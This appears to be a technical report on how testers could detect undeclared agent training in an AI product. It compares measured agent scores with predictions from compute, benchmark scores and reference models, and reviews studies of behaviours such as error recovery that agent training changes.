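The horizon grew more than a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but the first three figures hardly measure performance as an agent. They depend on 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks this short do not require agency. They could not run GPT-2 in their agent scaffold, so they gave it a zero on every longer task. They thought this reasonable because davinci-002, a far more capable model, scored zero on those tasks when tested. The horizon for GPT-3.5 falls in a gap between the longest single-step tasks and the shortest agent tasks, which take people about a minute.

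The data show a change between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In METR's basic scaffold, davinci-002 failed every task longer than a minute, while GPT-4 completed some of the easier ones. GPT-4 was a better model in general, and OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. davinci-002 was a base model without this training, so some of its failures may have come from not following the scaffold's format.

Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was small. Their intervals overlap widely, and the GPT-4o system card reports that METR found no significant improvement over GPT-4 on an earlier set of 86 tasks. METR's January 2026 revision lowered the estimates to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (interval 1.6 to 6.9) and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight chat model from December 2024, reached 18 minutes on the older tasks.

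A model with a five-minute horizon can sometimes complete longer tasks. GPT-4's 80% horizon was about 58 seconds, which implies a slope β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-4 has a 12% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour. The true chance may be lower, because METR discovered in March 2026 that a statistical error had made all its curves slightly too shallow. Even so, a suspect product that completes a single one-hour task has done something GPT-4 might occasionally have done, whereas completing most such tasks is well beyond what GPT-4 could do.

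### Why predicting text can teach goal pursuit

It may seem odd that a model trained to predict text can act as an agent at all. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives an explanation based on how people produce text. A writer has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. These lead to an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

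(B, D) ~ p_agent, then I ~ p_intention(· | B, D), then U ~ p_utterance(· | I).

A language model is trained only on text, but the beginning of a document contains evidence about its writer's beliefs and goals, which affect what comes next. A model that infers them will predict the rest better, so training rewards this inference even though it is not an explicit objective.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of its articles without labeling who wrote them. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the time the network wrote statements that this type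 believes. The network could imitate an author with consistent beliefs even though it had no consistent beliefs as a whole.

Experiments with larger models support the same conclusion. Andreas describes one by Belinda Li and colleagues that used text adventures and laboratory instructions. These texts alternate between what someone observes and what they do, much like an agent's trajectory. The models tracked the state of objects, such as whether a beaker was full. When the researchers edited that internal record to show the beaker as empty, the models stopped writing instructions to pour it out. In another experiment, describing the answerer as a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from 38% to 58%.

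A scaffold that states a goal in the prompt relies on the same mechanism. On this account, a model that predicts people better should also be a better agent, even without training on agent work.

The argument doesn't establish how far such imitation can go. Andreas describes the evidence as narrow and task-specific, and lists long-term memory and planning among the components missing from 2022 language models. Those models could read only a few thousand tokens, too few for a complete description of an agent's beliefs and goals, which would explain some of AutoGPT's wandering. People also tend to publish finished solutions and leave out the failed attempts, so models probably learn more from ordinary text about carrying out a successful plan than about recovering from a bad one.

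### How little agent training these models had

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were very probably never trained as agents. METR had to use substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the originals, and it is less clear that the substitutes were never trained this way. OpenAI advertised them as equivalent in performance, but their training data may have been different.

Whether GPT-4 had agent training is less certain, because OpenAI's technical report on the model gave no details of how the company built the training data. OpenAI had some agent data by then, since in 2021 it had fine-tuned a model called WebGPT to browse the web and collect evidence for its answers. No public evidence confirms or rules out that OpenAI used those records for GPT-4. The loops and lost goals in the 12-task study suggest that any such training was slight.

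From mid-2023, describing models as untrained for agent work is wrong in a narrow sense. That June, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 that it had fine-tuned to recognise when a program's function would help and to write the call in the right format. The 12-task study used the March version, which predates this training, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o came later. Training a model to write single calls removes some of the format errors that end an agent's run early, but it differs from training the model to pursue a goal over many steps.

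METR's data provide a weak test of how much training in function calls mattered. On METR's original tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November 2023 version had 8.6 minutes. In the January 2026 revision, the two were almost equal, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The revision may hide a small improvement, because METR ran the March version on its old software and the November version on its new software, and GPT-4o had done somewhat worse on the new software than on the old. Any benefit from the training was far smaller than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

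A developer that gathers text from the open web in 2026 may train its base model on some agent runs without planning to. AutoGPT's users began posting records of its runs online in the spring of 2023. Few such records existed by October of that year, when GPT-4o's training data end, but later collections can contain many more. Before using a recent base model as an example of a model without agent training, a tester should ask how its developer filtered the data. Comparisons between GPT-4 and the base models that researchers tested as agents in 2026 should also account for the dates of their training data.

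## Predicting ability from the training a developer declares

A product's score on agent tasks is evidence of hidden training only if the tester can predict, with a margin of error, what score the declared training should have produced. The difference between the measured and predicted scores is the product's capability gap, which counts as unexplained when it is clearly larger than the margin of error.

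### Declared compute

The simplest prediction starts from compute, the amount of calculation that went into training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a research group's database of AI models, gives a common rule for language models:

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Within a family of models, which share a design and a training recipe and differ mainly in size, benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve:

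score ≈ σ(a + b · log C).

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's time-horizon curve. The tester estimates a and b from models whose training is public, then plugs in the suspect product's declared compute.

The values of a and b differ between families and change as methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimate that each year developers need only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. A product whose developer declared its training honestly could therefore match a two-year-old model that used 36 times as much compute. The yearly rate is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects Epoch's claim that training efficiency improves exponentially. If the true rate were threefold a year, the two-year factor would be 9 instead of 36.

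Differences in data quality widen the margin further, because a developer that selects better text can get a better model from the same number of tokens. The compute figures are often uncertain too. Epoch's 90% ranges run from a factor of 3 in either direction for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative entries.

Epoch AI also uses the relationship in reverse, to estimate compute from benchmark scores. This is the closest precedent for inferring hidden training from results. Epoch fits a curve for each benchmark using models with known compute, then uses the curves to estimate the compute behind a model whose developer disclosed nothing. It estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a comparison of Chinese and other developers. It called these figures more speculative than most of its estimates.

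Epoch checks the method by leaving out some benchmark results and seeing whether the estimates hold. This shows that the estimates are stable, but not that the developer used that much compute. Epoch also excludes these estimates from any study of how benchmarks relate to compute, because including them would make the reasoning circular. A tester looking for agent training has to avoid the same problem by establishing each reference model's training from evidence other than its agent scores.

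### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

In January 2025, many people doubted that the Chinese company DeepSeek could have trained its V3 model as cheaply as it said. DeepSeek declared that the training took 2.79 million hours of processor time and cost $5.6 million, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*. The declared time was less than a tenth of the training time of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 substantially outperformed.

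Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* explains why the claim looked suspicious. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule above gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks. Anyone who used Llama's curve to predict V3's scores would have found that V3 did far better than predicted, and might have concluded that DeepSeek was hiding compute.

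Epoch first checked whether the declared hardware could have done the declared work, and found that it needed to run at only about 23% of its theoretical speed, which is low for a large training run. Epoch then attributed the gap to algorithmic progress, since V3 had several design improvements that Llama 3 70B lacked, and possibly to better data. It found no evidence of underreporting.

Part of the argument was about what the "$6M" headline figure covered. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* called it wrong because it left out experiments and equipment, and put DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history well above $500 million. The declared cost of the final run could still be accurate. A tester who relies on a curve fitted to older models can mistake an honest developer for a dishonest one. A detailed technical report cleared DeepSeek, but a closed product may not have one.

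The same analysis shows that total compute is a poor guide to post-training. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek spent about $1 million turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length. One step was fine-tuning on some 800,000 examples, or roughly 6.4 billion tokens. Two passes over that data take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the pretraining compute. If fine-tuning on trajectories takes a similar amount of compute, a developer could hide it in the rounding of an accurate compute figure.

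### From ordinary benchmarks to agent scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid much of the trouble with compute by predicting a model's performance from its scores on other tests. They propose that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into a few basic capabilities, but that models with the same basic capabilities get the same results on harder tasks, whatever their family.

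The researchers began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). They applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums that preserve most of the variation. If B_m is the list of model m's scores and γ holds the weights, the model's capabilities are

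S_m = γ · B_m.

Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, close to an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

Compute enters through a separate equation for each family f:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f.

In families with a consistent recipe, this line fitted the first component well (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The last equation connects capabilities to the success rate Y on a harder task:

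Y_m ≈ h · σ(β · S_m + α).

The number h sets the height of the curve. The researchers kept it between 0.8 and 1, and it came out as 1 in most experiments. β and α have no subscript f because they are the same for all families. A better recipe raises S_m and therefore the prediction, so the tester doesn't need to know how fast algorithms improve. The equation also works for products whose developers never disclosed their compute.

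To test this on agents, Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure with models trained to follow instructions. They used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Curves fitted only to much weaker models predicted the held-out scores accurately. The programming benchmark HumanEval had a large weight in both predictions, so programming skill was a good sign of agent ability.

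Only three held-out results support this conclusion, and they date from a time when models had little agent training. That is partly an advantage here. GPT-4 performed about as well on agent tasks as its ordinary skills implied, which is what one would expect if OpenAI had given it little special preparation for them.

The method is likely to underestimate hidden agent training in a newer product. Training on software tasks may raise the HumanEval score along with the agent score, and a higher HumanEval score raises the predicted agent score. Practice on the ordinary benchmarks also raises the prediction. A developer that neglected those benchmarks would cause the opposite error, because its product's agent score would look surprisingly high. The tester should repeat the prediction without the coding benchmarks and see how much the gap between the predicted and actual agent scores changes.

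### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a tester has 20 reference models without agent training and has measured them all on the same 200 agent tasks. The fitted curve, in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), is

log-odds = −3.0 + 0.8 · S₁ + 0.3 · S₂ + 0.45 · S₃.

The suspect product's ordinary benchmark scores give it S₁ = 2.0, S₂ = 0.5 and S₃ = 1.0. Its predicted log-odds are −0.80, or a success rate of 31%. The product completes 116 of the 200 tasks, a success rate of 58% and log-odds of 0.32. The capability gap is the residual in log-odds, 1.12.

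The margin has to cover several errors. The reference models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.40, because models with the same general skills differ as agents. The position of the curve at this point is uncertain by 0.25. Testing on only 200 tasks adds 0.14. If these errors are independent, the standard error is

√(0.40² + 0.25² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.49,

and the residual is 1.12 ÷ 0.49, or about 2.3 standard errors. With 20 models and four fitted numbers, the 95% range for an honest product runs from 14% to 56%. The observed 58% is just outside it.

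An honest product would score at least this high about 2% of the time, so a tester who examined 50 honest products would expect to find one that did. This 2% is the denominator of the likelihood ratio for a gap at least this large.

Most of the margin comes from the scatter among reference models, so better predictors would reduce it more than extra test tasks would. Testing on 2,000 tasks instead of 200 would only reduce the standard error from 0.49 to about 0.47.

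### Predicting from selected test items

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) looks for better predictors among individual test items. It draws on about 60,000 items from 19 ordinary benchmarks, ranging from logic puzzles to single function calls. The method favours items that rank models in nearly the same order as the agent benchmark does, and items that capture much of the general variation between models. It then fits a regression that predicts the agent score from 100 chosen items.

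The researchers tested PACE on 14 models. For each model, they chose the items and fitted the regression using the other 13, then predicted its score. The average error across four agent benchmarks was 3.8 percentage points, with 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.8 on GAIA. PACE also identified the better agent of two models about 84% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agent tests.

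An error of two to six points would be small enough to expose a large capability gap, but PACE's reference models are unsuitable for finding one. They include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, all from a period when developers routinely trained models for agent work. The regression therefore predicts how well a model with certain skills performs if it has had the usual agent training. A product secretly trained for agent work would fall on the regression line and show no gap, while one that truly lacked such training should fall below it. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for a model trained by a substantially different method, so even a score below the line would need careful interpretation.

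The chosen items are also hard to interpret. Of the 100 items chosen to predict performance on SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text and code, 65 test image understanding. Song and colleagues suggest that these items separate the leading models most sharply, whereas most of the models can already do the coding items. An item can thus predict well because of which companies made the 14 models, and such a relationship could easily fail for another company's product.

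*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) builds test questions for base models from agent work. Some questions show the model the first steps of a successful trajectory and ask it to choose the next plan from several options or write the next command. Others ask where a bug is or which repair works. The prompt usually includes three solved examples, so a base model that can't yet follow instructions can still answer.

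The researchers wanted such a test because ordinary benchmarks had predicted agent scores poorly. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. Scores on GSM8K and on EvalPlus, a programming benchmark, also correlated weakly with SWE-bench results, while APTBench scores correlated strongly.

The two studies compared different sets of models, which may be why this result seems to contradict Ruan and colleagues. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and notes that such correlations are higher when the models span many years, because an old model and a new one rank in the same order on almost any test. Ability is much harder to predict among six models with nearly equal MMLU scores. By 2025, developers also differed in how much agent data they used, so part of the 30-point spread may come from agent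 training, the effect a tester is looking for.

APTBench is less suitable for computing the expected score. Agent data in pretraining probably raises a model's APTBench score, which would also raise any prediction based on it and hide the gap. APTBench could be more useful for comparing base models directly. Qwen3-4B scored 38.8 on the software questions, while the similarly sized SmolLM3-3B scored 24.3. Qin and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to whether the developer optimised the pretraining data for agents. But they didn't control for other differences in the data, so a high score alone would not show that a developer had used trajectories.

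Some scores also reflect problems with format or length. The largest GLM-4.5 model scored 0% at writing the next command in a bug-fixing run, while a smaller model in the same family scored 27%. A tester who treated the zero as a measure of ability would badly underestimate the larger model.

### General ability and agentic strength

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho and colleagues give the equation behind it:

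score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)).

In this equation, C_m is the capability of model m (no longer its compute), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, the researchers could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

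One number predicts METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85). The fitted formula, in minutes, is

time horizon = exp(3.69 · C_m − 4.58).

The formula predicts horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, 7.0 minutes for GPT-4o and about 3 hours for GPT-5, all within about a third of METR's estimates. These errors are small compared with the differences between model generations, but the prediction is sensitive to C_m. A change of 0.1 in C_m, which is less than the difference between GPT-5 and o3, multiplies the predicted horizon by about 1.4.

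The index can also show where a model is unusually strong. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the full index and re-estimates each model's capability from one kind of benchmark. The published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI's example is a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, which makes it better at mathematics than its general level implies. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports such differences for nearly every generation of Anthropic's models. A tester could compute the same difference for agent benchmarks, after removing them from the general index so that they don't affect both scores.

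Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looks for patterns that a single number would miss, by applying principal component analysis to benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The first component captured about half the variation and had positive weights on every benchmark. The second had positive weights on agentic tests, such as doing office work in a simulated company and operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on the second component were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

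This second component measures how strong a model is at agentic work relative to its other abilities, so a model that is excellent at both agentic work and mathematics can score low. GPT-5 was among the five lowest-scoring models, although its time horizon was about 15 times as long as GPT-4o's. The component therefore doesn't measure agent training, and a developer could hide such training from it by improving the model's other abilities too.

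The component is also statistically fragile. Epoch calls it borderline significant and had to fill in missing scores from similar models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities in language models, mainly because they examined different sets of models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, finds a separate axis for agentic capabilities, defined by long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro. But only 6% of its table of scores was filled, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that newer releases in a product line tend to be better.

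### Giving every model the same preparation

All these methods are attempts to calculate what undeclared preparation contributed to a score. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) propose removing its effect by experiment instead. They define "training on the test task" as any training that prepares a model for the kind of work in a test without using the test's own questions. They regard such training as legitimate, but it makes comparisons misleading.

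They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, using the regression

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θ · N + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, c_e is the point at which compute starts to help, and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

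The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared because the older models gained far more from this training, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

To check this explanation, the researchers created the effect on purpose. They fine-tuned some older models on the practice material and compared them with untouched copies. They also rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, as multiple-choice questions. Newer models had shown no real advantage on the original versions but showed a large one on the rewritten versions.

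| Comparison | Difference before equal training | Difference after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Newer and older models, rewritten ARC | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
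| Newer and older models, rewritten HellaSwag | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and in time everyone did it.

A tester can use the same procedure to look for past preparation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clean reference model completes 20% of agent tasks and the suspect completes 42%. The tester gives both the same agent training, and they rise to 45% and 47%. The reference model has gained 25 points and the suspect only 5, which shrinks the gap between them from 22 points to 2. This would suggest that the suspect had already had similar training. If the suspect had also gained 25 points, reaching 67%, a difference in general ability would be the better explanation.

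No one has shown that the procedure works as well for agents. The multiple-choice practice material was only 30 million tokens, whereas agent training can take billions of tokens and many simulated computers. A suspected model might also gain little from fine-tuning because it is already near the limit of what its size allows. The tester needs the weights, or at least a fine-tuning service that accepts trajectories. The NVIDIA experiments are mildly encouraging, since versions of one model with and without trajectories in mid-training ended within four points of each other after the same fine-tuning. The published results are also averages over groups of models, and an individual product could differ from the average for many reasons.

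### The shortage of clean reference models

Every method except PACE assumes that models without agent training are available, but by 2026 most strong models have had some. The remaining models without it are old or small, unless someone builds new ones for the purpose.

Results from Ruan and colleagues suggest that a modest number of models may be enough. In a related task, they predicted how much models gain from step-by-step reasoning almost as accurately with 12 well-chosen models as with all 47. Their recommended sets consist of models such as Llama 2 and Falcon, which probably had little or no agent training. But these models are far weaker than a product from 2026, so the tester would have to extend the curve well beyond the data. Even GPT-4, the strongest model in their agent tests, has a time horizon of only a few minutes.

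Agent scores for old models are also somewhat unreliable. In the four-axis version of the index, four of the ten runs disagreed with the other six on the scores of 18 models, all on the agentic axis. All 18 models were either small or from 2022 and 2023. These are the models a tester would most want as clean references. Few people ran long agent tasks on them at the time, and researchers have had little reason to do so since.

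Small recent models are trained with up-to-date data and methods, but their results may not carry over to large ones. On APTBench's software questions, Qwen3's average rose from 24.3 with 1.7 billion weights to 38.8 with 4 billion, then only to 41.6 with 8 billion. A tester who extrapolated from the two smallest models would predict much too high a score for the 8-billion-weight model.

The shortage increases the margin of error. With 8 reference models instead of 20 in the worked example, the 95% range would widen to between 10% and 64%, even with the same standard error. The observed 58% would then no longer count as unexplained.

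It is also a mistake to fill out the set with models that had some agent training. These models raise the curve, so the prediction is too high for a product whose training was declared honestly, and the gap shrinks for one whose training was not. A large gap would still be meaningful, perhaps more so, but a small one would be very little evidence of whether the developer had trained agents.

Purpose-built reference models avoid most of these problems. A laboratory with an open training recipe could train the same model twice, once with agent data and once without. Comparing the two would show how far agent training moves a model of that size and date from its predicted score. This is expensive at the scale of the strongest products, and the laboratory would also have to filter agent records out of its web text. A regulator enforcing a ban on agent training would probably have to pay for such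 models itself, because companies have little commercial reason to build a strong model deliberately bad at agent work.

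## Which behaviours change when a model is trained on agent work

Agent training changes some behaviours more than others, and a success rate combines many of them. Almost any recent model can write a valid tool call, for example, but models without agent training are much less likely to go back and fix a patch that failed its test. A tester who knows which behaviours change most can look for them in a suspect product's trajectories, as evidence in addition to its capability gap.

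The obvious way to find these behaviours is to compare a model before and after its developer adds agent data. This is hard because base models haven't learned to follow instructions or take turns in a conversation, so their runs in an ordinary scaffold tend to break down early. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, ASAP, for getting around this problem.

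### Running a base model as an agent

ASAP treats an agent run as one long document that the model continues. Each step consists of a heading, some reasoning and a command between two tags. When the model writes the closing tag, the software stops the model, runs the command, adds the output to the document and lets the model continue. ASAP doesn't use a chat format or change the model's weights.

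A model's score can depend heavily on the format. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the base model of Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% in this format but only 4% when the whole exchange had to be in JSON, a strict data format. A tester who tried only JSON would have concluded that the model could hardly act.

To help the base models, each document also opens with the first three steps of a run on the same task by a model that can already follow instructions. These steps demonstrate the format and may show which files are relevant, but Qin and colleagues checked that they did not reveal the repair. If the base model tries to submit before editing anything, or keeps repeating an action, the software gives it one short hint. If it does the same thing again, the run ends.

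Without the three opening steps, Qwen's success rate fell from 33% to 24%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 fell from 42% to 28%. Part of the measured ability to start a task therefore comes from those steps rather than from the model. The software's hints also affect how often models escape from loops, the behaviour of most interest here, since a base model may have escaped only because a hint prompted it to try something else.

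### The same model before and after trajectories

Qin and colleagues used ASAP on saved versions of a 30-billion-parameter model that they had pretrained in five stages. The first stage was general. The second used higher-quality text, including questions with answers and examples of instruction following, but no trajectories. The last three stages included trajectories. Each saved version attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified eight times.

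During the second stage, the share of the model's tool calls that were valid rose from 80% to 97%. But at the end of that stage, only 36% of its runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and it solved 10.15% of the tasks. By the end of the third stage, 64% of its runs produced an applicable patch, and it solved 27.30% of the tasks. It also edited source files and tested its changes more often, and got stuck repeating commands less often.

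Most of the improvement came early. The model already solved 23% of the tasks two thirds of the way through the third stage, and the last two stages together added only about three percentage points.

In the final third of that stage, the model's success on agent tasks rose by 4.35 points, while its average on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.09. A prediction based on that average would have missed almost all of the improvement on agent tasks.

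### Separating trajectories from longer context

The third stage also lengthened the training passages from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. A model that can't use what it read earlier in a run will probably edit less and solve fewer tasks, even if it has learned how to act. The researchers could test the second-stage model only by extending its context beyond the length it was trained on. The rise from 10% to 27% is therefore the combined effect of training on trajectories and training on longer passages.

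Developers often train long-context and agent skills together. *GLM-5* (2026) describes lengthening the model's context in three steps and adding more long documents and synthetic agent trajectories in the later ones. *TrajLong* (2026) describes a method that turns trajectories into exercises in reading long texts, and reports gains on both long-context and agent benchmarks. If the skills overlap this much, a tester can't easily attribute an improvement to one of them.

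The mid-training experiment by Singhal and colleagues better separates the effect of trajectories from that of long passages, because the versions with and without trajectories both trained on long passages. The three-point difference between these versions came from a single scaffold, OpenHands. Across six scaffolds, the average score was 59.8% with trajectories and 49.9% without them. The model with no mid-training averaged 48.1%, so longer passages and natural software data contributed little to the improvement.

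Running a product in several scaffolds may expose agent training that is barely visible in one. NVIDIA's trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, including some of those in the test, so part of the benefit may come from familiarity with those scaffolds. A tester could reduce this problem by writing a new scaffold. All of NVIDIA's versions also received some agent training in fine-tuning, so the result may not extend to a model with none.

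### Base models and their post-trained versions

Qin and colleagues also compared two base models with the versions that their developers had post-trained. The table gives the shares on SWE-bench Verified.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Made a valid source edit | 70.0% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
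| Tested its work | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Explicitly submitted its work | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |

The base models already edited and tested in most runs. The post-trained models differed from them more in what they did after testing. Valid new edits after a failed test were 32 percentage points more common in the post-trained Qwen than in its base model, and 29 points more common in the post-trained MiMo. Explicit submission was 32 points more common in the post-trained Qwen and 62 points more common in the post-trained MiMo.

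These differences don't measure the effect of post-training precisely, because the two groups worked under different protocols. The base models had ASAP's opening steps and hints, while the post-trained models used the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold. The submission figures are the most doubtful, because ASAP stops a run after 30 steps and a model that runs out of steps cannot submit. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *LEGO-RL* that the post-trained Qwen3.5-35B took about 47 turns per run at the start of their further training.

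Du and colleagues also measured that model's success on SWE-bench Verified in three other scaffolds and got between 57% and 64%, compared with 49% in the ASAP study. Changing the test conditions can therefore shift the score by as much as Qwen's 15-point gain from post-training. MiMo's 36-point gain is harder to explain this way. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training an earlier model in the same series with large-scale reinforcement learning for agents, so MiMo-V2.5 very probably had a lot of it too.

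Post-training also includes instruction following and other training unrelated to agents. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder models that could already follow instructions, fine-tuned them on 491 successful trajectories, and tested them in the same scaffold before and after. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning and 20.6% after.

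Those trajectories average roughly 19,000 tokens each, or about 9 million in total. That is very little data for model training, yet training on them nearly tripled the success rate. The effect on loops was less consistent. The share of runs in which the model repeated an action three times in a row fell from 40% to 21% in the smallest model, but only from 29% to 24% in the largest.

### How models learn to recover from errors

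Early research found that models had little ability to correct their own errors without help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems with no outside feedback. The models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse.

A year later, researchers could train some of this ability into a model. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the SCoRe method. Over ten attempts at mathematics problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash never did better than on its first try. The version trained with SCoRe continued to improve slightly after its second attempt and then levelled off. Standard multi-turn reinforcement learning failed here because the model learned not to make corrections.

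An agent can usually notice its mistakes more easily, since a failed test or an error message shows that something is wrong. SCoRe involved no tools, so a developer could use a similar method on a question-answering product without training an agent.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, isolate recovery in agent work more directly. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns by putting both versions in identical situations and sampling 16 possible next actions from each. In ordinary situations, the trained version was no better at choosing a single step, and perhaps slightly worse. It had the better average action 47% of the time in a programming task and 43% of the time in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes.

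The result reversed when the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand. The trained version then chose better 67% of the time in programming and 66% in the game. It was also more likely to complete the task. In programming, it succeeded from 38.5% of these error states, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version. Both versions have the same size and pretraining and started from the same mistakes, so this is good evidence that agent training itself can teach a model to recover from mistakes, at least a small model on short tasks.

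Recovery uses up turns, so the trained model's advantage depended on the turn limit. With a quarter of the usual limit in the programming task, the trained model solved 29% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 34% for the untrained version. With the full limit, it solved 59%, compared with 48%. A tester could therefore vary the turn limit and see whether the suspect product gains more from extra turns than its reference models do. However, a developer could easily remove this sign by varying the limit during training. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the model reached 38% with few turns and still did well with many.

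Results from a larger model seem to conflict with this. When Du and colleagues gave the post-trained Qwen3.5-35B further reinforcement learning on software tasks, the share of runs that succeeded despite a failed command rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. But the model checked its own work more often, rereading a file after editing it in 98% of runs, up from 74%. It also looked at about twice as many files before its first edit.

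The difference may arise because this model already recovered from most failed commands at the start, many of which were probably minor mistakes such as a wrong file path. If so, recovery would help distinguish little agent training from a moderate amount, and self-checking would help distinguish a moderate amount from a lot. No one has yet tested this on otherwise identical models with increasing amounts of agent training.

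Other studies also find more checking. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the average number of different commands that a model used to verify its edits rose from 2.0 to 2.5 during reinforcement learning. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 long office tasks and then tested it on software. The share of runs that included a formal test nearly doubled, although the model had seen no software tasks in this training. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in such a result. If the result is correct, a tester can look for changed habits without knowing which tasks the developer used.

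Error recovery rates also vary widely among models sold for agent work. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked errors that arose naturally while agents used desktop programs. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of them, Kimi K2.5 from 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. A mediocre recovery rate therefore doesn't rule out hidden agent training. Recovery speed doesn't help either, because the median was two steps for each model.

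### Ranking the behaviours

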